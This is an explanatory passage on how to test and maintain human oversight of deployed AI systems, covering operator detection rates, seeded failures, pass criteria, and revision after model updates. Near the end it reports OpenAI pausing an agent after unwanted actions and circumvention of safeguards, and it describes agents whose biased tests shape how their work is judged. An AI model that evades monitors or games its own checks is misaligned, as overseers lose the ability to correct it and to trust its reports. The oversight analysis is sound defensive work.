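
Suppose the operators in the example made 28 of their 44 overrides on wrong outputs and 16 on correct ones. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that operators override, which is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they override, which is 16 ÷ 160 = 10%.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing such results with signal detection theory. The theory separately measures how well people can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones (sensitivity) and how readily they report an error given the same evidence (response bias).

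In the standard model, each output seems more or less suspicious to the operator, who overrides it if its suspicion level passes a threshold. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs seem suspicious too. Lowering the threshold produces more hits (wrong outputs overridden) and more false alarms (correct outputs overridden), but it doesn't make the operator any better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

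If suspiciousness follows a bell curve for each kind of output, and the two curves are equally wide, sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Here z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.8. Operators who override at random have a d′ of 0, no matter how often they override.

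A deployer can use the distinction to choose a remedy. Operators with low sensitivity need better evidence, more time or more skill, while those with good sensitivity who rarely override may only need different instructions or a manager who stops penalising delays.

The method also works for unfair outputs, but testers must first agree on a standard of fairness. An output can be fair by one standard and unfair by another, so the choice of standard determines which overrides count as hits.

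### Inside and outside the domain

An average over all cases can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong outputs in the test came from inside the validated domain and 20 from outside, and that operators caught 18 of those inside (90%) but only 10 of those outside (50%). The average catch rate would be 70%.

With only 20 cases, the 50% hit rate outside the domain has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70% (Wilson's method). The interval inside the domain is about 70% to 97%. If the true hit rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in only about one test in 70, so the operators probably catch fewer errors outside the domain. But the test is too small to show whether they catch a third of those errors or two thirds. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would take nearly 100 wrong outputs from outside the domain.

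Testers also have to count false alarms separately inside and outside the domain. Suppose each half of the test contained 80 correct outputs. If operators wrongly overrode eight in each half, their sensitivity fell from about 2.6 inside the domain to 1.3 outside, so they were much worse at recognising errors there. If 15 of the 16 false alarms came from inside, sensitivity was about 2.2 in both halves, so operators could recognise errors equally well but were more reluctant to override outputs in unfamiliar cases. The hit rates are the same in both scenarios, but operators need better evidence in the first and clearer instructions in the second.

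### What happens when errors are rare

In the test, the operators reduced the number of errors from 40 to 28, counting the 12 they missed and the 16 correct outputs they rejected. If wrong outputs are rarer in service, the same operators could add far more errors than they remove. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, so the system alone makes 100 errors. With a 70% hit rate, the operators miss 30 of them. With a 10% false-alarm rate, they also reject 990 of the 9,900 correct outputs. If each of those rejections becomes an error, the total is 1,020, over ten times as many as without oversight. On the same assumption, these operators reduce the number of errors only if more than 12.5% of outputs are wrong.

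In many jobs, a rejected output leads to a second check instead of an error. The operators would then send 1,060 outputs for checking, 70 of which are wrong. At five minutes each, the checks would take 88 hours.

People also behave differently when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. For professionals, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

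*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research consistently attributes most of this change to a higher threshold, not to lower sensitivity. People come to expect no target, so they demand more evidence before reporting one. The table shows the effect of a higher threshold on 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, if d′ stays at 1.8. The last column gives the total harm if missing an error does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

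| Operators' threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 70% | 10% | 30 | 990 | 1,020 | 2,490 |
| Higher | 30% | 1% | 70 | 99 | 169 | 3,599 |
| Very high | 10% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 100 | 4,510 |
| No operator | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |

If all errors count equally, even the best threshold leaves about 98 errors, so the operators are almost useless. Only higher sensitivity would help. If a missed error is 50 times as harmful, the operators halve the harm by keeping the threshold they had in the test, and they lose most of that benefit as they become more reluctant to override. The deployer therefore has to weight the two kinds of error before judging whether the operators are too cautious.

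A test in which 20% of outputs are wrong measures sensitivity efficiently, but it probably overstates the hit rate in service. If the error rate in service were 1%, a test that matched it would require operators to judge 10,000 outputs to encounter 100 errors, which would take 667 hours at four minutes per output.

Testers should give operators the same amount of feedback, with the same delay, as they get at work, because feedback can affect how readily people report rare hazards. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which people became more reluctant to report rare hazards only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. The feedback had repeatedly confirmed that there was nothing to find.

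### Seeding failures into ordinary work

Airport security uses threat image projection to spread testing over screeners' normal shifts. The system adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other threat to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then gives feedback. Many countries require the method, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

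The method measures performance under real working conditions and at a fairly low rate of threats, but its results depend on the quality of the images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

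Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. If they caught all the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. A deployer who plants false forecasts or altered scans should therefore ask experienced operators whether they can recognise the fakes, and score detection of the realistic ones separately.

Measuring only the hit rate also rewards indiscriminate alarms, because a screener who flags every bag catches every threat. The organisation therefore has to count alarms on ordinary bags too. The same applies to a hospital that adds scans with known bleeds to a reading queue.

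Seeding can also change the performance it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers added trials that always contained a T, followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the added trials.

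Practice on seeded failures is useful if the real failures resemble them. But grid engineers who regularly see seeded sensor faults may get better at spotting those faults without getting better at noticing that a factory has closed. Their score would then overstate how well they handle departures from the validated domain in general. Testers can check for this by holding back several kinds of failure and using each only once.

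Other results are less favourable to seeding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which short bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. Seeding is therefore better established as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it.

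When a deployer seeds failures into live work, software has to withdraw each false output before anyone treats a patient or switches a power line because of it. The deployer should test that software before seeding any failures.

### Asking operators what they know

Situation-awareness probes can help explain why an operator missed a failure, which the miss alone doesn't show. In the best-known version, developed by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what they have noticed, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's records.

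In a test, a grid engineer might have to name the most heavily loaded line, say whether the forecast is operating within its tested conditions, and predict which line would overload first if demand were 20% higher than forecast. An engineer who knows that the forecast is outside its tested conditions but follows it anyway may lack the time or authority to override it, while one who doesn't know may need a better display.

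The questions have to be about the actual state of the system, not just which readings matter, an objection Wickens and colleagues raised about the nuclear study. Pausing for a probe also interrupts the task, and a question about the forecast's tested conditions reminds the operator to think about them. Experimenters can instead leave the displays on and measure how quickly the operator finds the answer, but this tests the display as much as the operator's awareness. Neither version measures whether the operator would have acted in time, so probes can explain a test result but can't replace the test.

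### Testing the whole control room

Nuclear regulators require a broader test. NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing the human side of plant designs, includes a step called integrated system validation, in which representative crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator that reproduces the final combination of displays, alarms, procedures and staffing. Evaluators measure the plant's condition and the crew's actions, situation awareness and workload.

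Two features would transfer well to AI systems. First, the applicant decides in advance which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. The applicant must resolve any failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the design can be accepted. Second, the guide warns against selecting too many scenarios that are easy to run, follow familiar patterns or can only turn out well. The scenarios also include failures of instruments and displays, so crews have to work with unreliable information. For an AI system, the equivalent would be scenarios in which the model gives confident wrong outputs while everything else works normally.

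Testing crews in a simulator can expose problems between components, such as an alarm that sounds while the only person who may stop the system is on the phone. But simulator time is expensive, so these tests usually involve few crews. If eight crews all handle a scenario correctly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 31%. Reviewers therefore have to combine the results with engineering analysis and earlier tests.

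The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed human-factors guidance for machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them, EASA asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain and to inform users when they don't. Training must include procedures for responding to those warnings. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that also cover human factors. A tester can trigger an out-of-domain warning during a busy approach and time the crew's response. To test the crew's own judgement, the tester would also need a scenario in which inputs leave the domain without triggering a warning.

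### What experiments on combined performance have found

Many studies have compared AI alone, a person alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

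| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both together, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Both together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person alone was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People performed better on average with AI help, but people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. A deployer who compares the combination only with unaided people could therefore report an improvement even when the AI alone would have been more accurate.

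Two tasks from one of the pooled papers illustrate the last two rows. The AI system was 73% accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI.

The pooled results do not show that oversight works better outside the validated domain, where the system's accuracy may fall below the person's, because they compare different tasks rather than the same operators before and after the system leaves that domain. Leaving the domain can also make the person's task harder, as it did in Liu and colleagues' recidivism tasks.

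Showing explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference on average. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving each part to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it. Their average result was positive but not statistically significant. The effects varied greatly between experiments, so none of these averages can predict the result in a particular workplace.

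In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies and argue that the average is too pessimistic. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, the human–AI combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

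The contrast was sharper when people saw explanations, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help only after people have learned which explanations go with correct answers. However, none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could have caused the contrast. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Deployers should still test operators after they have had time to learn the system, and repeat the test with new operators if staff turnover is high.

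Healthcare studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a separate meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help didn't perform significantly better or worse than the AI alone (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.45 to 3.44). The interval includes both a large benefit and a large loss, so the experiment was too small to show whether the physicians improved on the AI's performance.

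### Setting pass criteria

The deployer should write the criteria before the test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can later justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible. For each row of the domain record, the criteria should set a maximum weighted harm, a minimum hit rate, a maximum false-alarm rate and a time limit that even slow responses must meet.

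A pass is stronger evidence that oversight works when the test includes more seeded failures. Suppose the deployer wants 95% confidence that operators catch at least 80% of failures.

| Seeded failures | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true hit rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% |

Short tests therefore reject most good teams. Seeding more failures would solve this without passing more bad teams, whereas relaxing the criterion would pass more of them. The figures assume that results are independent. If every operator misses the same altered scan, those misses are evidence about only one type of failure, so the test needs many types of failure as well as several operators.

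Some results should block approval whatever the average score. Approval should fail if operators repeatedly miss a severe failure that no other safeguard catches. It should also fail if the person and the AI together do more weighted harm than either would alone, in which case the deployer should use whichever does less harm. Finally, approval should fail if operators have no real control. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or making a decision that the workplace ignores by default. Testers should press the stop button and check that an override takes effect.

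Missing evidence is also a reason for the deployer to refuse to rely on operators. If the test included no cases from outside the validated domain, a high score doesn't justify relying on operators there. The deployer can limit this refusal to the untested conditions, but then needs a fallback for those conditions that doesn't depend on the operator.

In the worked example, operators caught 10 of 20 wrong outputs outside the domain, which fails an 80% criterion. They caught 18 of 20 inside it, which isn't enough either, because two misses are acceptable only in a test with at least 30 wrong outputs. The deployer could run a new test with 100 wrong outputs. It shouldn't keep adding cases to the old test until the operators pass, because each extra check of the results gives a weak team another chance to pass by luck.

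## Revising the domain and the operators' authority after deployment

Operators pass their tests with one version of the model, one set of sensors and the conditions at the time. All of these change after deployment, so the deployer has to keep revising the domain record and what operators are allowed to do.

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people follow results over many cases and change the model, the task or the organisation. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining. When overseers in one layer find a risk they can't deal with, they pass it to another. The layers describe roles, so the same radiologist can correct a report in real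 time and flag a pattern to the systemic layer.

### One departure, from report to restored use

Suppose a hospital uses the tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, and two of its scanners receive new software that smooths the images more.

| Step | Layer | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Real-time | Radiologist | Override the output and report the missed bleed |
| Pattern | Systemic | Clinical safety officer | Whether several reports belong together |
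| Interim restriction | Systemic | Clinical lead | Suspend the tool on the two scanners and tell the vendor |
| Cause | Systemic | Digital health team, with the vendor | Whether the new software explains the misses |
| New tests | Systemic | Governance committee | Which results would justify restoring use |
| Briefing | Systemic | Senior radiologist | Whether every reader knows the new limits |
| Restored use | Systemic | Governance committee | Where the tool may run again, and under what conditions |
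| Check | Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether the evidence meets the law and the contract |

The first three rows closely follow the radiology example of Gaube and colleagues, in which a governance committee can also limit the tool to certain patient groups. The other rows extend their scheme.

In two weeks, radiologists report nine missed bleeds. Six came from the two scanners, which produce 20% of the head scans. If misses were spread at random across scans, six or more would come from those scanners only about one time in 330. But the safety officer has probably also compared shifts, wards and age groups, and with enough comparisons something unlikely turns up by chance. So the cluster doesn't prove that the scanners are to blame, but it justifies a restriction that the hospital can easily reverse.

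The clinical lead may be away if the sixth report arrives on a Saturday night. The hospital could let the senior radiologist on duty suspend the tool immediately but allow only the clinical lead to lift the suspension.

To find the cause, the digital health team can process the same raw scans with the old software and the new, then run the tool on both sets. If the tool finds 19 of 20 bleeds in the first set and 12 in the second, the new software caused the drop, because the patients and their injuries are identical. The hospital can then go back to the old software, which returns the scanners to conditions the domain record already covers. If it keeps the new software and the vendor retrains the model, every row of the record needs checking again.

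Once the radiologists have passed a retest with the new version, the committee might restore the tool on one scanner for a month while a second radiologist reads a sample of the scans. It might then restore the tool on the other scanner.

### Narrowing on suspicion, widening on evidence

A deployer should require less evidence to restrict a system than to widen its domain. A restriction usually causes some delay or extra work, but widening the domain on weak evidence exposes people to failures that nobody has measured.

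Experience in service can support a wider domain, but only if somebody checks the outcomes. The imaginary driving system had completed 30 trials in fog without a failure, which put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 10%. Suppose it then completes 300 more drives in fog and drivers report no failures. The bound from those drives is roughly

3 / (number of drives × share of failures that drivers report)

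The bound is 1% if drivers report every failure, 2% if they report half, and 10% if they report one in ten. At 10%, the bound from the 300 drives is no tighter than the one from the 30 trials.

For a row with no evidence, such as snow, the deployer can't gather evidence through ordinary use without operating the system outside its validated domain, which it wants to avoid. It can instead run the system in the background, where nobody acts on its outputs, and compare them with what happened. This works well for a demand forecast but is less conclusive for a car, because a different steering decision would have changed what followed.

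Operators' authority needs the same treatment. If reviewers have approved 400 requests of one kind from an AI agent and later checks found no problems, the deployer may want to drop the approval step. If the requests are independent, these results support a failure rate below 0.75% for that version of the agent and those tasks. That may be good enough for deleting temporary files but not for paying invoices. If operators instead fail a retest in some row of the record, the deployer has to switch to another fallback for that row.

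Organisations may find it easier to appoint someone to widen a domain than someone to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues examined public documents about AI agents inside AI companies and found a named role with the authority to expand deployment but none with the authority to contract it. They stress that a role with the authority to contract deployment may exist without being public.

### What should reopen validation

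| Trigger | Why the old evidence may not apply | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New site or users | Conditions differ, and the new operators haven't taken the test | Run the system in the background and test the operators |
| Changed sensors or data | The same facts reach the model in a different form | Restrict the affected inputs |
| Drift | The cases or their correct answers have changed | Compare with the fixed reference sample and recent outcomes |
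| Clustered overrides | The errors may share a cause | Look for a common device, place or group of people |
| Near misses | The system failed, although nobody was hurt | Count each one as a failure in the record |
| Model update | The new version may make different errors | Run both versions on the same cases |

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives medical examples of several of these. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a new format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity's diagnosis with a rare condition can lead many more people to be examined for it, which changes how common the condition is among the patients the model is used on.

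Hatherley points out that if two hospitals update their copies of the same product on local data, the copies can give different diagnoses for patients who are identical in all relevant respects.

Near misses matter because they are more common than harm. If operators catch 70% of wrong outputs, ten wrong outputs lead to seven near misses and at most three cases of harm, so an organisation that investigates only harm ignores most of the evidence of the system's errors.

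A deployer can't repeat every test after every report, so it should decide beforehand how many reports require retesting a row. A scanner change may affect two rows, while a new model affects all of them.

### When a better model makes the team worse

Operators learn which outputs to doubt, and a new version of the system can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible to the extent that it stays right wherever the old version was right. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the 95% accurate model with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

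In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the old model makes 50 errors, all on 100 patients with kidney disease. The doctor checks those 100 patients and catches 80% of the errors. The new model makes 20 errors, all on 200 patients over age 80, none of whom has kidney disease.

| | Old model | New model, at first | New model, once the doctor has relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 50 | 20 | 20 |
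| Patients the doctor checks | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Errors left | 10 | 20 | 4 |

The updated model makes 60% fewer errors, but at first twice as many get past the doctor. Refusing the update would also be a mistake, because eventually only four errors will get past. If the number of patients is steady and the doctor keeps checking the wrong ones during three months of relearning, the hospital needs another five months to make up for the extra errors.

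Relearning could easily take that long. The model predicts whether patients will return within 30 days, so the doctor may wait up to a month to learn that it missed a patient who came back. If the model wrongly predicts a return, the patient joins a support programme and stays well, so the error looks like a success for the programme.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with online workers on the imaginary production line used in their study of error boundaries. Workers judged 150 objects. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct AI recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for doing the work themselves. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. Those whose updated AI made new kinds of error scored lower than workers who kept the 80% version. Scores improved when the update introduced no new errors. Performance stabilised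 again as people learned the new pattern, but unlike doctors, they had a simple rule to find and saw the result of every decision.

The researchers measure compatibility as a share:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples, then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital. The larger training set improved how well the models ranked cases by risk, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right, ranged from only 40% to 76%. At 40%, the new version can match the old one's accuracy only if that was no higher than 62.5%, so better ranking may not have meant more correct answers. The jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is also probably bigger than a routine update, so these figures may not apply to routine updates.

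When the models are accurate, the score has the opposite problem and looks reassuring whichever errors the new version makes. In the doctor's case it is 930 ÷ 950, or 98%, although the old version made none of the new version's errors. A deployer should therefore also ask what share of the new version's errors are new.

Developers can reduce new errors during retraining. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

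total loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary training loss over all cases, D is the same loss counted only on the cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much weight D gets. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little performance, but high compatibility could require giving up more.

Operators still need to know what changed. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for when users can't understand how or why an update has altered a system's behaviour. Possible remedies include reports on each version and explanations of why two versions give different answers, though Hatherley cautions that each has limits or risks. People may not notice on their own that an update has made a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update lowered its performance, and other research in which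 simply telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures.

From a list of the 20 patients whom the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, the doctor could see that they are all over 80. A notice that the model is now 98% accurate would not help her, and it might make her check less. The hospital can produce the list before release by running both versions on past cases with known outcomes. It can also have a second person check patients over 80 during the first weeks after release. Frequent updates make this harder, because operators may get a new version before they have learned the last one.

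### How regulators handle change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, became final in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes three parts of such a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

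Once the FDA has cleared or approved the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each. Other changes may still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. For the bleeding tool, a plan might allow retraining for new scanner models if the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds in a specified test. Extending the tool to children would probably require a new application.

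An advantage of such a plan is that the manufacturer commits to its criteria before it has a new version to sell. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's own modifications, so when a hospital changes its scanners, the hospital has to notice and respond. Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally enforceable.

The FDA has not yet settled its approach to medical devices that use generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it issued a discussion paper describing several ways to monitor these devices after release, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper sets no policy, and manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)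 lists other parts that can change a device's behaviour, including its prompts, document retrieval method and user interface. A deployer should therefore treat changes to these parts as possible model updates.

Mondaq also reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could get useful devices to patients sooner, and monitoring can reveal problems that testing missed. It would also expose some patients to failures that longer testing might have found, so the exchange is reasonable only if someone reads the monitoring reports and can restrict the device quickly.

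Rules for automated driving also rely on reports on vehicles in service. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. In the United States, a federal order from 2021, amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes. Crash reports alone would miss many departures from the validated domain. Waymo made its changes after the San Francisco blackout because vehicles had stalled, not because they had crashed.

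### A pause and a limited return at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a revision cycle for an AI agent. The company had given some staff monitored access to a model that works on its own for long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model behaved in unwanted ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just each action. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.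 In July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed.

OpenAI was right to restrict use before it had a remedy and to test the remedy before restoring access. Its evidence for the remedy is limited, however, because it gives no counts and it replayed situations that had already caused trouble, which shows little about new kinds of failure. The model also didn't always attempt the same unwanted action in the replay. An independent team could have run a stronger test with new scenarios.

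The account also omits who ordered the pause and who approved the return. A user who wants a task finished has a reason to let a paused session continue, so someone not involved in the task should review a sample of those decisions.

### How revision fails

The best early sign that reports are going unread is the age of the oldest unanswered one. Another sign is that operators file fewer reports while overriding the tool as often as before. If radiologists still override the tool 40 times a month but their reports have fallen from 12 to one, the tool probably hasn't improved. They may have learned that reporting has no effect. The safety officer can prevent some of this by telling each reporter what happened to their report.

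Restrictions can lapse under commercial pressure, often through small decisions that each seem sensible. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen with coding agents, though they haven't confirmed the pattern in practice. In their account, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of work grows. Productivity targets and alert fatigue contribute to all three problems, so several safeguards weaken together.

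A rule that has caught nothing for a year may still be useful. If it guards against an event expected once in five years, it has an 82% chance of catching nothing in any given year. A growing number of old exceptions is a sign that restrictions are lapsing, and so is lifting a restriction without attaching a test result. Every exception should expire on a set date, but a restriction should stay until a named person removes it.

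A domain can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. A hospital might buy the bleeding tool for its emergency department, and a year later two wards and a clinic are also using it. The deployer can detect this by calculating the share of current use that falls in rows of the domain record that have no test evidence. If that share rises from 2% to 15% in six months, the domain has widened without evidence to support it.

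With AI agents, the standard for judging their work may shift too. Carlucci and colleagues point out that people gradually come to judge an agent's later work against its earlier code, tests and documentation. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests can come to share it. A sign of this problem is a growing share of tests that the agent wrote and no person checked independently.

The people who run a system may be the last to act on these signs, since they bear the burden of any restriction. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish combined figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because details such as gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. The auditor could compare the number of exceptions, the delay between alert and intervention, and the workload per reviewer from one period to the next.
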